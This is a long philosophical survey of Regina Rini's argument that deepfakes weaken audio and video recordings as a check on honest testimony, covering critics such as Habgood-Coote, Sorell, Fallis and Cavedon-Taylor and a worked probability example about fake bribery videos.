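# Rini's epistemic backstop: how deepfakes weaken recordings as a check on testimony

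## Rini's argument that recordings keep testimony honest

A deepfake is a realistic audio or video recording, made or altered with machine learning, that shows something that did not happen. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, argued that recordings help keep what people tell one another reasonably honest, because speakers know that a recording can expose a false account. Few people notice that recordings have this role in public life. If people come to distrust all recordings, this check on testimony fails, even if no deepfake ever fools anybody. Rini put this worry ahead of the usual one, which is that deepfakes will deceive people. For example, voters might believe a fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe, and the candidate might lose as a result.

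In *Deepfakes*, a survey for the journal *Synthese*, Cavedon-Taylor counts Rini's paper as one of two that set the background for philosophical work on deepfakes. In the other, from the same year, Don Fallis argued that deepfakes reduce how much information a video carries.

### Testimony and its two norms

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any case, in court or elsewhere, in which someone tells others that something is so and they believe it on the speaker's word. People have time to check only a small part of what they believe, so without testimony they would know very little. Rini starts from a widely held view that hearers have a default right to believe what a credible person tells them. They lose that right if they find evidence against the claim or evidence that the speaker is unreliable. Philosophers disagree about whether the right is basic or derives from something else,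 and Rini leaves the question open because little in her argument depends on it.

Rini argues that the default is reasonable because speakers are answerable to two norms. Sincerity requires them to mean what they say, and competence requires them to know what they are talking about. Rini illustrates the difference with Michael Cohen, who admitted to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2019 that he had spread falsehoods for his former client Donald Trump. Cohen had called Trump a cheat, someone who breaks the sincerity norm. When a congressman asked what he would call himself, he answered, "A fool," someone who breaks the competence norm.

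Fear for one's reputation enforces both norms. People who regularly pass on falsehoods come to look like liars or idiots, so even a speaker with no good will has a motive to be truthful. But a reputation suffers only when others discover the falsehood, which recordings make more likely.

### Correcting false accounts

Rini uses the term "epistemic (knowledge-related) backstop" for the role of recordings as a check on testimony. The backstop has two functions. In acute correction, a recording exposes a false account or settles a confused one after the event. In passive regulation, speakers are more honest and careful because somebody may have recorded them or the event they are describing.

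Her leading example of acute correction is the "smoking gun" tape. For more than a year, President Richard Nixon told Americans that he had not interfered with the FBI's investigation of the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate complex. But he had installed a secret recording system in the Oval Office, and on the tape of 23 June 1972 he approves a plan from his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. The CIA would ask the FBI to stay out of the matter, on the pretence that agents were about to uncover secret CIA work (Miller Center, *Smoking Gun*). The Supreme Court unanimously ordered the tape's release on 24 July 1974, and Nixon gave it up on 5 August, according to Watergate.info's *The Smoking Gun Tape* (1972). His resignation letter is dated 9 August (National Archives, 2014).

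Rini draws attention to Nixon's aides, who had assured the public that the president was innocent. This made them part of a chain of testimony that began with Nixon. Many loyalists felt that he had used them, and his closest defenders turned on him. Though Rini does not say so, it also mattered that the White House itself released the transcript, because nobody could then plausibly suggest that Nixon's enemies had made it up.

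The second example is from Japan. In April 2018, a weekly magazine published sexually suggestive remarks that Junichi Fukuda, the top civil servant in the Finance Ministry, had allegedly made to a female reporter, along with parts of an audio recording. Fukuda denied harassing anyone. According to Rini, he conceded that the voice perhaps resembled his but said he could not be sure, because he only heard his own voice from inside his body. He resigned within about a week.

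Rini simplifies the story a little by having the reporter release the recording herself after Fukuda's denial. According to an Associated Press story by Mari Yamaguchi in the Macau Daily Times (2018), the reporter gave it to the magazine after her boss at TV Asahi said the network would find the incident difficult to cover. Fukuda also argued that the published extracts lacked context. Neither the denial nor this argument helped him much. His own minister said the voice sounded like Fukuda's, according to the Taipei Times (2018), and on 27 April the ministry acknowledged the harassment and docked his retirement pay, as The Japan Times (2018) reported. By then TV Asahi had corroborated the recording by confirming that its employee made it.

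Recordings can also settle confusion among honest witnesses. A crowd watched John Kennedy's assassination in 1963, and people sincerely disagreed about where the shots came from. Investigators could check the witnesses' accounts against Abraham Zapruder's home film, but the film could also mislead. Rini cites the journalist Max Holland's theory that the first shot came before Zapruder started filming. On this theory, investigators created inconsistencies by trying to fit all three shots into the film's running time, and conspiracy theorists then seized on those inconsistencies.

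### Deterring them in advance

Rini considers passive regulation more important than acute correction. Tapes like Nixon's are rare, but the thought that a recording might exist can influence anyone who describes a public event, including the great majority whom no recording ever contradicts. She gave an everyday example in an interview with Zan Boag for the magazine *New Philosopher*. If someone is describing what happened on a street corner last Thursday, the possibility that somebody filmed it gives them a reason not to exaggerate and to admit when they are unsure. She mostly has in mind small effects like this, which discourage people from their ordinary habit of bending stories in their own favour.

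Rini suspects that people mislead one another significantly less than they did before recording became widespread, but her evidence is thin. She offers an example and no measurements. On 9 May 2017 President Trump fired James Comey, the director of the FBI, who alleged that he was fired for refusing to help suppress an investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Three days later Trump tweeted that Comey had better hope there were no "tapes" of their conversations. Comey and the press called on Trump to release them. In June Trump conceded that he had made no recordings and had none. Rini says many observers counted this against Trump and in favour of Comey. As FBI director, Comey would have known about Nixon's tapes, and he presumably chose his words with the possibility in mind that Trump had tapes too.

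Comey's own evidence to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2017) fits this reading only in part. He said that it "didn't dawn on me originally" that there might be a tape. The FBI's leaders had thought it was his word against the president's, with no way to corroborate his account. Some days after the tweet, Comey woke in the middle of the night realizing there might be a tape, and he then asked a friend to share the contents of a memo with a reporter. Fear of a recording therefore cannot explain the care he took over the memos, which he had been writing since his first meeting with Trump. It can still explain why the public had reason to believe him in June, when he repeated his account knowing that a tape might contradict it. The episode also shows that the prospect of a recording can embolden a speaker who expects it to support him, an effect Rini does not dwell on.

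Rini limits the claim to public events. Most people don't expect to be recorded at home, but on a city street they know that security cameras and strangers' phones are probably recording them. The claim applies to ordinary people as well as famous ones. The Zapruder film showed a president, but the testimony it corrected came from ordinary bystanders. Rini suggests that philosophers overlooked the role of recordings because they prefer conditions of knowledge that hold in any society, and recording is a historical accident. The first known audio recording dates from 1857 and the oldest surviving film from 1888. That is recent by philosophical standards, but long enough ago that nobody alive in a wealthy country remembers life without recordings.

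### What deepfakes were in 2017 to 2020

Deepfakes reached the wider public in December 2017 through an article by Samantha Cole in *Motherboard*. Reddit users were putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos, and one of them, with the username "deepfakes", had released a free program for doing it. The program learns a model of a person's face from a lot of footage, then lays that face over someone else's in another recording. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) describe how a *New York Times* reporter used 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to put his own face on Pratt's body, with a semi-realistic result. They expected faster progress from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another evaluates how well they match real examples. The results guide the next round of fakes.

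In the summer of 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted about 15,000 deepfakes on the web, 96% of them pornographic. Many amateur ones had blurred jawlines or odd blinking, but researchers had more advanced systems. By 2016 a system called Face2Face could impose a famous face on an actor in real time, and a year later VoCo let a user change what a recorded voice said by editing the transcript. Rini was writing about where this technology would lead in five or ten years. She did not expect detection software to solve the problem, partly because forgers can train their systems against the detectors and partly because corrections seldom reach as many people as the original fake. She was right at least about the quality of the fakes. According to *Deepfakes and Democracy* (2025), a competently made deepfake is now nearly indistinguishable from a genuine recording.

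### From one disputed tape to general distrust

The damage begins with what Rini calls a backstop crisis, a public dispute that a recording should settle but that someone prolongs by plausibly dismissing the recording as a deepfake. She asks readers to imagine Nixon claiming that his enemies had used VoCo to fake the recording of him, which nobody would have believed in 1974.

In Rini's fuller scenario, a politician joins a television news programme by video call and, under pressure, says something offensive. Pundits declare the politician's career over. Then the politician's staff announce that the politician was nowhere near a camera, and that the person on the screen must have been an actor using real-time deepfake software. Experts examine the footage millisecond by millisecond, some certain that a lip movement is artificial and others that no algorithm could fake a particular blink.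 After days or weeks without a clear result, people believe whichever side they already favoured. For Rini, the dispute itself is the crisis, largely regardless of who was right, because a whole public sees that someone can reasonably challenge a recording that looked conclusive.

A politician who was lying in that scenario would benefit from what Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend, which is that deepfakes make it easier for liars to escape accountability for things that really happened. The dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, since the excuse works only on people who know that convincing fakes exist. It benefits one wrongdoer, while Rini is concerned with what everybody else loses each time somebody uses the excuse. That loss can also occur when no wrongdoer is escaping accountability. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after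 suffering a stroke, and some of his opponents said that a machine had generated it. The video was probably genuine, and the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Bongo had no misdeed to hide, but his opponents' accusation still weakened trust in the recording.

Rini predicts that after several such crises, people will distrust recordings by reflex. In her terms, a recording now counts as perceptual evidence, which works like seeing or hearing the event oneself. It would become testimonial evidence, which is only as good as the honesty and competence of whoever supplies it. People could then no longer use a recording to overrule other testimony.

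Speakers' motives change next. Someone tempted to lie about a public event no longer needs to worry much about a stray video, because they can always reply that it is a deepfake, and that might even be true. The temptation grows only if speakers think enough people would accept this excuse. Hearers then have less reason to take strangers' word, even on matters where nobody ever produces a recording, because strangers have less reason to be sincere and competent.

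Rini calls these claims "speculative and somewhat vague", and they are vaguest about timing. She writes of motives that slowly erode and of a "slow-boiling" disorder, but also of a sudden collapse and of having little reason, within a few years, to trust strangers. The difference affects how the prediction can be tested, because a few years without major disruption would count against a sudden collapse but be little evidence about a slow decline.

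### Why Photoshop caused no such collapse

People have known for a century that photographs can be faked. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched in print for pictures of fairies that two girls in Yorkshire had taken. He considered whether they had posed drawings in front of the camera but ruled it out, partly because of one girl's "frank nature". Sixty years later the women admitted that they had done so. Stalin's retouchers removed disgraced comrades from official pictures, and from the 1990s Photoshop let anyone with a computer alter photographs. Yet people still mostly take one another's word, so trust might survive faked video too.

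Rini has four replies. The first is psychological. She argues that recordings absorb people more than still pictures do, perhaps because they unfold over time as experience does, so losing faith in them would be more of a shock. Her evidence is that people pay to watch films but seldom pay to look at photographs. This is the weakest of the four replies, because the evidence shows how absorbing moving pictures are rather than how much people rely on them as proof.

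The next reply concerns fakes made to order. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that no camera had caught the alleged incident, though more than 100 reporters were present. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. The videos settled the matter because no one believed that a forger could produce two matching videos overnight. Once people think that a forger could, a campaign in the same position can dismiss the videos as fake, and a second recording no longer does much to confirm the first.

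Machine learning also lets propagandists mass-produce contradictory videos of the same event and flood the public with them, as they already do with written fake news. They succeed if people give up on judging sources and believe whatever suits them, even if nobody believes a particular video. Rini concedes that the same technology may eventually undermine photographs too.

Rini's last reply, which she thinks may be the most important, is that video was already the backstop for photographs. In late 2019 a picture circulated on Twitter in which Joe Biden appeared to be nibbling his wife's finger at a campaign event. A journalist who suspected the image was doctored looked for video of the event and found that it showed something only slightly less strange. As Rini explained to Boag, a still can make a yawn look like a shout, so people who doubt one ask to see the seconds before and after it.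 By the time Photoshop made photographs easy to fake, people were already using videotape to settle disputes. On this view, the loss of trust in photographs did little harm because people could check video instead, but they don't yet have a similar check on video. The reply is strong, but it also shows that one check can replace another, which leaves open whether video could get a backstop of its own.

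Rini considers a more optimistic response, which is that people should never have relied on recordings so heavily and that deepfakes may break the habit. She thinks this sets too strict a standard for evidence, and that the change would do harm even if the standard were right. People managed before recording existed, with norms suited to a world of eyewitnesses and newspapers. But nobody alive grew up with those norms, and people forced to return to them might become gullible or paranoid. Rini also doubts that 19th-century habits would work now that news crosses the world in an instant. The old norms were also unfair to members of marginalised groups, who were especially likely to be disbelieved. Smartphone videos of police violence against Black Americans have sometimes forced a doubting public to accept what it would not believe from victims.

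### The four premises

The argument has drawn several kinds of criticism. According to *Deepfakes and Democracy*, Rini has given the most detailed defence of the pessimistic view of deepfakes, and the philosophers Harris, Habgood-Coote and Sorell have challenged her account of what recordings do for testimony. Others accept much of that account and doubt that deepfakes will do the damage. Rini does not number her premises, but the argument needs four, and it fails if any one of them is false:

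1. Recordings regulate testimony. They correct particular false accounts, and the chance that one exists makes people more honest and careful when they speak about public events.
2. Recordings can do this because their authority does not rest on anyone's word.
3. Deepfakes remove that authority, mainly through repeated public disputes in which people plausibly dismiss recordings as fake.
4. Testimony then becomes less trustworthy, because speakers have lost a motive for honesty and no other check makes up for it.

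## Whether recordings ever stood apart from people's word

Rini thinks recordings can overrule testimony because they are a different kind of evidence. She takes this idea from philosophers of photography, who wrote mostly about still pictures, and extends it to audio and video.

### Seeing through a photograph

Walton (1984) argued in *Transparent Pictures* that photographs are transparent, meaning that people who look at a photograph of a dead relative literally see the relative. Rini's example is Looty, Queen Victoria's Pekingese, which British troops had stolen from the Chinese emperor's Summer Palace. Friedrich Keyl painted Looty in 1861, and William Bambridge photographed her in 1865. On Walton's view, people who look at the photograph see Looty herself across time, much as they could have seen her across a park through a telescope. When they look at the painting, they see only Keyl's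 picture of her.

Cohen and Meskin set out Walton's reasons in *On the Epistemic Value of Photographs*. If the relative had been smiling, the photograph would have looked different. A careful painting may also depend on the scene in this way, but only through the painter's beliefs, whereas a camera has no beliefs. If Keyl had wrongly believed that Looty had a white paw, he would have painted one.

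*Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) defends the claim that someone looking at a photograph today can literally see a dog that died 140 years ago. Many philosophers find this odd. Rini needs only the weaker claim that a photograph informs people about as reliably as their own eyes would have.

In *Factive Pictorial Experience*, Hopkins argues that what people see in a traditional film photograph is factive, provided that the camera, the film and the developing all worked as they should. A mental state is factive if it cannot be wrong. Seeing is factive, for example, because nobody sees that a bus is full unless it is full. Hopkins extends this to film photographs because information passes from the light to the film to the print, and no stage depends on what anyone believes about the scene. A courtroom artist who mistakes a woman for a man will draw a man, but a photographer who makes the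 same mistake still gets a picture of a woman. Hopkins says the claim's application to digital photography depends on whether that works as the same kind of system.

Rini takes her key terms from Cavedon-Taylor's *Photographically based knowledge* (2013), which argues that photographs give perceptual knowledge and handmade pictures give testimonial knowledge. People believe both photographs and testimony by default, but they have different reasons for doubting each. In his later survey, Cavedon-Taylor illustrates this with a point from Richard Moran. A photograph is just as good a record even if the photographer turns out not to be offering it as a true one, whereas hearers lose their reason to believe a statement if the speaker turns out not to be asserting it.

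Rini gives an example from her own experience of trusting a photograph over a painting. In a Berlin museum she saw Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of the Temple of Concordia at Agrigento, in Sicily. She had been to Agrigento and felt that something in the picture was wrong, but couldn't say what. Later she looked up a photograph and realised that nobody could see the temple and the town from that angle. Klenze had rearranged them for a better composition. The photograph settled the matter in favour of her memory because, in her view, perceptual evidence normally outweighs testimony, and the painting was only Klenze's testimony.

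If deepfakes reduce recordings to testimonial evidence, a video will have the same standing as Klenze's painting, and Rini thinks recordings will then no longer serve as a backstop. Anyone contradicted by a video could say that its maker was lying, and the public would have to weigh one person's word against another's.

The temple example doesn't fully support this conclusion. Rini looked up her photograph when Photoshop was already in use, and elsewhere she suggests that Photoshop may already have reduced still photographs to testimonial evidence. If so, testimonial evidence corrected the painting, and recordings can still correct errors after being reduced to that status. Rini could reply that many visitors have photographed the temple and none had a motive to change its position in the picture. But that reply relies on people's motives and agreement between sources, which her critics think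 gave recordings their authority all along.

### Relying on a practice

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that Rini presents a false choice between trusting one's own senses and trusting another person, because people often trust a whole social practice instead. He builds on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of instruments, in which someone who reads a thermometer depends on strangers having designed, made and maintained it properly, even though they are not taking anyone's word for the temperature. Goldberg calls this diffuse dependence. Another philosopher, Dominic Lopes, had made a similar point about photographs. Digital tools made them easy to alter, yet no catastrophe followed, because the professions that use photographs as evidence treat manipulation as misconduct and punish it.

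On this account, recordings never had the independence that Rini attributes to them in her second premise. Deceptive deepfakes break the norms of making and sharing videos, but people already broke those norms when they cut footage misleadingly, changed its speed or captioned it falsely. Deepfakes therefore make an imperfect practice less reliable without changing what kind of evidence recordings are. A defender of Rini might accept this and say that deepfakes break the norms so badly that nobody can rely on video at all. Habgood-Coote answers that photographers have faked pictures so often that, by the same reasoning, nobody could have learned anything from photographs either.

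### A long history of fakes

His evidence comes largely from two historians, Mia Fineman and Andie Tucher. Photographers were combining negatives almost from the beginning, often just to add a sky that their plates could not capture. William Mumler went further, using multiple exposures to make "spirit photographs", which appeared to show ghosts and seem to have convinced much of the public. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The newspaper worried that fake photographs would ruin reputations and confuse historians, as people now worry that deepfakes will.

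In 1871, after the fall of the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government, Eugène Appert faked a series of political photographs showing its crimes. He photographed the streets and posed actors separately, then replaced the actors' heads in the pictures with those of real Communards and painted over the joins. He sold the results as prints and postcards with dates and lists of names, and one caption gave the time of a massacre of Dominicans as half past four. In the 1930s a historian still took them for real photographs of staged events.

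Newspapers were little better. An editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that "everybody 'fakes'". In the 1880s, reporters had used "fake" as a neutral word for adding colourful details to a story. By the late 1890s they were presenting themselves as professionals who reported facts, and the word had become an insult. Press photographers then used "faker" against colleagues who manipulated pictures. According to Tucher, this helped make news photographs trustworthy without new technology. Habgood-Coote suggests making "deepfake" an insult in the same way, as well as closing forums and taking down free software for making deepfakes.

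The norm took decades to establish and never covered everyone. In the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing "composographs", faked pictures of current scandals. Recordings could also mislead even when nobody had faked them. Until the 1980s, manufacturers and printers set up colour film for white skin, so photographs often hid dark-skinned people's faces in shadow.

Nearly all of this concerns still photographs. Rini would answer that people could check photographs against video. That may explain why trust survived Photoshop, but it can't explain why trust survived Mumler and Appert, who worked before there were motion pictures to check against. For these cases, she could reply that few people owned cameras in 1870, so hardly anyone was choosing their words with a possible photograph in mind, and there was not yet a check for fakes to take away.

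Habgood-Coote also cites newsreels about the Spanish-American War of 1898, whose makers staged cavalry charges and filmed toy boats as naval battles. The deception in those films lay in the staging, since the camera accurately recorded what was in front of it. Filming toy boats could not make a particular admiral appear to confess to a crime. Appert's pictures are closer to deepfakes because they put real people's faces on actors' bodies, but each one took skilled handwork. This history shows that trust in recordings can survive a great deal of fakery, but not that trust in video can survive fakes that anyone can make cheaply. In 2023 Habgood-Coote could still point out that convincing deepfakes were difficult to make and that recent ones of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin were "not remotely believable", but that part of his argument is much weaker now.

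Rini could also question whether the newspapers' remedy would work again. Press photographers had names, employers and colleagues, so their profession could shame them. Her backstop depends heavily on amateurs, such as Abraham Zapruder with his home-movie camera and strangers with phones, and an anonymous forger has no professional reputation to lose. Editors can still refuse to publish unverified footage, and Keith Raymond Harris bases his argument about trusted sources on that. But editors can't vouch for every video that might embarrass someone who exaggerates.

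### A weaker second premise

Habgood-Coote is right on the main point, though, and Rini's own sources partly agree. Hopkins says that photographs are factive only when everything works as it should, which he says isn't the case with airbrushing, and that some of the relevant norms "govern the conduct of people". Rini herself adds the condition that photographers have followed standard norms. So anyone who trusted a recording was already trusting people not to tamper with it.

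Rini could concede this and weaken the premise. Trusting people not to tamper with a film is different from believing what they say. Even if Zapruder had been a habitual liar, his film would still have been good evidence as long as nobody had altered it. The backstop requires only that recordings be independent of the people whose accounts they check. Her phrase "quasi-independent check" fits this reading better than her talk of perceptual evidence does.

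Under the weaker premise, Nixon's tape can still outweigh his testimony. But Rini can then no longer claim that recordings drop suddenly from one kind of evidence to another, and the harm depends on how much less reliable they become. A decline in reliability could still be serious. A witness who lies once in a thousand statements and one who lies once in three both give testimony, but only the first can settle an argument.

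Public distrust alone might also weaken recordings as evidence. In *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, Cohen and Meskin reply to Cavedon-Taylor that viewers' attitudes to photographs help explain why photographs are valuable as evidence. If the same is true of video, a genuine recording loses some of its value when the public stops trusting recordings, which is close to what Rini fears.

### Sources that check one another

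In a footnote, Habgood-Coote doubts that testimony needs a special kind of evidence to support it. Perhaps people check many sources against one another, and no single source is the basis for trusting the rest. A court can learn a lot from several witnesses who have not spoken to each other, even if it doubts each of them. If all knowledge of public events works like this, turning recordings into one more kind of testimony "would not be such a disaster".

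This describes much ordinary fact-checking well, and it fits some of Rini's own cases. TV Asahi's word helped confirm the recording of Junichi Fukuda, and the evidence against Corey Lewandowski was more convincing with two videos from different angles than with one. But agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent. Rini's point about fakes made to order applies here, since one forger could produce both angles.

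Rini could add that checking sources against one another works worst where she thinks recordings matter most. When two people were alone in a room, as with Fukuda and the reporter, there may be no other witnesses to compare. The hearer is then likely to believe whoever has the higher standing. Rini's remark that the public has often disbelieved marginalised people until a video appeared supports this reply. Without trustworthy recordings, sources could still check one another, but less well, and people with lower standing would lose the most.

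### Sorell on who fears a recording

Sorell (2023), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, attacks the first premise. He accepts that recordings are a kind of backstop, but denies that they regulate testimony in general or that they are the only thing that does. His example is Adam, who leaves a casual acquaintance a voicemail saying that he is hard at work when he is in a bar. Being recorded barely restrains him. Sorell then supposes that a security camera films Adam walking drunkenly to his car, that Adam knows this, and that the police stop him. Adam may now tell the truth, but probably because of the police's powers and the penalty for drunk driving.

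Sorell concludes that the thought of a recording influences only people who expect someone to hold their words against them, such as celebrities, suspects, people in a dispute, and people whose partners distrust them. In these cases recordings have what he calls a "formal corroborating role", as they do in criminal trials and investigative journalism.

The voicemail is a poor test of Rini's claim because it records Adam's lie, not the event he is lying about. On her account, he should worry about footage from the bar instead, but he has no reason to think his acquaintance will ever see any. The car park is a better test, and Sorell is probably right that the camera there adds little, since the police can test Adam's breath. It would add more if the police wanted to know who had started a fight.

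These replies support the first premise for disputes but not for everyday talk. If recordings discipline only people who expect a challenge, losing them would hurt trials, journalism and complaints against powerful people. People would still have almost as much reason to believe a stranger's account of what happened in the street. Rini's broader conclusion depends on the effects on ordinary speakers, which are small and unmeasured.

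Sorell also takes Rini to say that recordings were the last line of defence against false testimony, and argues that they never were. People around the world watched the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 on live television, yet millions of Donald Trump's supporters denied it or explained it away. Sceptics never accepted photographs of the Loch Ness Monster. People wearing hidden microphones can steer a conversation to get the answer they want.

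Rini answers part of this in her paper. She doesn't expect recordings to be infallible, and she acknowledges that they don't always stop people from lying and that not everyone accepted the Zapruder film. On uniqueness, she could reply that a check is worth having if it catches some falsehoods that other checks miss. After the Capitol attack, for example, prosecutors used recordings to corroborate criminal charges, as Sorell notes. The footage was effective in court even though it failed to persuade committed partisans.

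His point about public attention is harder to answer. Nixon's tape was devastating partly because most Americans followed the same few news sources, which broadly agreed on the facts. Audiences are now so divided that a single disputed recording is unlikely to shake everyone's confidence in recordings at once. Rini could reply that many smaller disputes would gradually have the same effect. But a divided audience also makes genuine tapes less effective, so if recordings settle fewer political arguments than they did in 1974, deepfakes may not be the reason.

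### The catch-22

Cavedon-Taylor, the philosopher whose account of photographs Rini borrowed, argues in *Deepfakes and Democracy* that pessimists like her look for the harm to democracy in the wrong place and understate it. Deepfakes quickly harmed women through fake pornography, but he finds no evidence that they disrupted elections as pessimists predicted. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign used fake pictures of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the public health official whom many Republicans disliked. About six months later DeSantis suspended his campaign and endorsed Trump. A study of similar attempts in ten other countries that year also found little effect on results.

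Cavedon-Taylor also doesn't think that pessimists can simply wait for better fakes to prove them right. Voice deepfakes were already good enough in 2019 for criminals to imitate a chief executive and get an employee who knew him to send them $243,000. He thinks forgers gain little from adding to the spin and lies in politics because there is already so much that voters take little of what they see at face value.

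The catch-22 is that if reformers made politicians more honest, voters would become more trusting, and deepfakes could then deceive them more easily. Deepfakes are therefore a reason, though not necessarily a decisive one, against making politics more truthful. Cavedon-Taylor considers this worse than a few disrupted elections because democracy depends on informed voters. He presents it as a possibility rather than a prediction.

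The evidence about elections counts against the fear that deepfakes will deceive voters. But Rini's main worry, the loss of trust in genuine recordings, could come true without changing any election result. The catch-22 arises only if voters who trust honest politicians also trust videos of unknown origin. Cavedon-Taylor calls this plausible but gives no direct evidence for it. Voters who had become better at judging evidence might well be more suspicious of an anonymous video.

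His picture of politics raises a different problem for Rini, though he doesn't press it. If recordings keep public speech honest, it is strange that political speech is still so dishonest after decades of cameras. She could reply that recordings can only check claims about what someone said or did, and most spin concerns motives, promises and the likely effects of policies. That defence is reasonable, but it means even a working backstop leaves much of political speech unchecked.

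## How much evidence a video loses when fakes are cheap

If recordings always depended partly on people's honesty, the harm from deepfakes depends on how much they reduce what viewers can learn from a video. Rini's third premise then holds only if the loss is so large that viewers can no longer trust a video over a speaker's word. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, proposed a way to measure this loss.

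### Measuring what viewers learn

Fallis takes his measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal R carries information about an event S if R is more likely when S happened than when it did not. The higher the ratio of P(R|S) to P(R|not-S), the more information the signal carries.

Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless snakes that look venomous. Predators that recognise the bright stripes of venomous coral snakes leave them alone, but some king snakes have similar stripes and no venom. Where these mimics are common, a predator learns less from seeing stripes, even though the coral snakes haven't changed. Similarly, a genuine video becomes weaker evidence when convincing fakes are around. Harris (2022) adds in *Real Fakes* that the loss depends on the viewer, since an expert who can tell the two snakes apart may lose nothing.

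People trusted video partly because it took so much time and money to fake, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), whereas anyone could always make up a sketch or a spoken statement. The example below, with made-up figures, shows what happens when faking video takes less of both. Suppose a video appears to show a politician taking a bribe. Before seeing it, viewers put the chance that he took one at 10%. If he did, the chance that such a video would appear is 60%. The false-positive rate is the chance that such a video would appear if he didn't.

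Suppose 10,000 politicians face similar suspicions, 1,000 of them are guilty, and 600 of the guilty ones appear in videos, one each. If the false-positive rate is 0.001, 9 of the 9,000 innocent politicians also appear in videos, and about 98.5% of the 609 videos show guilty politicians. If cheap fakes raise the rate to 0.1, 900 innocent politicians appear in videos, and only 600 of the 1,500 videos, or 40%, show guilty ones.

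At the higher false-positive rate, the video is still evidence, because it raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 40%. It would stop being evidence only if that rate reached 0.6, because a video would then be as likely to appear if the politician were innocent as if they were guilty. A second video from an unconnected source, with the same rates, would raise the probability from 40% to 80%.

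### From viewers to speakers

Fallis focuses on what viewers learn from a video, while Rini focuses on how people speak when they know a video might contradict them. Habgood-Coote considers Fallis's claim much milder than Rini's. He argues that a mere reduction in how much evidence videos provide doesn't support the fear that people are losing touch with a common reality.

But a quantitative loss can be enough for Rini's argument. When the false-positive rate is 0.001, a politician who denies taking the bribe has almost no chance of persuading a fair-minded viewer. At 0.1, the same viewer should think the denial is probably true. People deciding whether to lie can tell, without calculating these figures, whether a video would ruin them or only be disputed. The third premise can therefore be true even if videos keep some of their value as evidence.

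Speakers also care about the false-positive rate the audience assumes, which may be wrong. If the real rate is 0.001 but viewers think it is 0.1, they will give a genuine video too little weight, and the politician can exploit their mistake. The reflexive distrust Rini describes could therefore do damage before convincing fakes are common.

### Why animal signals usually stay honest

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept Fallis's measure and agree that deepfakes reduce the information in videos. They deny that the loss is likely to be serious, and extend this reply to Rini. They argue from biology, where many signals survive a good deal of cheating because several mechanisms keep most of them honest.

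Common interest is one thing that can keep signals honest. Nestlings usually beg only when they are hungry, because they and their parents both want the chicks to survive. Likewise, people who share family albums or browse Airbnb listings generally want pictures that show what things look like.

Other signals are hard to fake because of how the animal is built. Funnel-web spiders compete for webs by making them vibrate, which reveals their weight. If one spider outweighs the other by 10% or more, the lighter one retreats. A spider can do little to exaggerate its weight, although a biologist once made one seem heavier by adding a weight to its back. Atencia-Linares and Artiga think many cameras also make faking hard, because they work automatically and leave the photographer limited room to alter the scene.

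Faking can also take more effort than it is worth. A peacock needs a lot of energy to grow a large tail, and the tail makes it easier to catch, so weak males can't sustain one. Convincing deepfakes were similarly demanding in 2022. A child could film something with a phone, but a deepfake took a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, considerable time and plenty of good footage of two people who looked alike.

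Finally, animals and people punish cheats. Rhesus monkeys harass group members that find food without calling out, and newspapers and scientific journals severely punish contributors who manipulate pictures.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga add that it can make sense to trust a signal even when most examples of it are fake. An insect that visits a flower without pollen loses little, and it would lose more by ignoring flowers that do have pollen. But if the fake flowers eat insects, even a few may be enough to keep insects away. If most deepfakes showed cats in funny situations, people would do better to keep trusting videos and accept some false beliefs about cats.

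Their last argument is that fakers need people to trust video, just as a harmless snake with a venomous snake's stripes benefits only if predators avoid stripes. They therefore expect genuine and fake videos to reach a stable balance. But they concede that viewers might stop relying on video if faking it became as easy as recording it.

### Which safeguards still work

Faking is now much closer to being that easy. In a 2022 paper on the ethics of deepfakes, Rini and Cohen had already noted that making them took much less knowledge, money and time than other ways of manipulating video. By the end of 2025, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could make short, realistic clips with matching sound from a written description. Their users didn't need a graphics processor, dubbing skills or footage of a lookalike. Faking a particular person was harder because both companies restricted imitations of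 real people, but most of the obstacles that Atencia-Linares and Artiga listed were gone.

Generated videos are made without a camera, so the automatic working of cameras protects viewers only if they can tell which videos a camera made. The evidence on whether they can is mixed. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which people distinguished deepfakes from real videos no better than chance and overestimated how well they were doing. In a more recent study, reported by the University of Florida (2026), people outperformed AI detectors on videos. Those with better analytical and internet skills did better, and those in a good mood did worse. This result is only mildly reassuring, since people can beat the software and still make many mistakes, and the researchers tested particular kinds of faces and videos under controlled conditions.

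In the bribery example, viewers who judge at chance level gain nothing by being suspicious. They reject half of the fakes but also half of the genuine videos, so a video they accept still leaves the probability at 40%. If they could catch nine fakes in ten without rejecting any genuine videos, the false-positive rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 and the probability would rise to about 87%. Skill at spotting fakes could therefore restore much of the value as evidence that videos lose when fakes are cheap to make.

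Common interest still discourages people from faking the pictures in family albums. It does little to protect the recordings that matter most to Rini, which come from disputes where somebody gains if the public believes a falsehood. The threat of punishment still deters professionals from faking recordings but has little effect on anonymous forgers.

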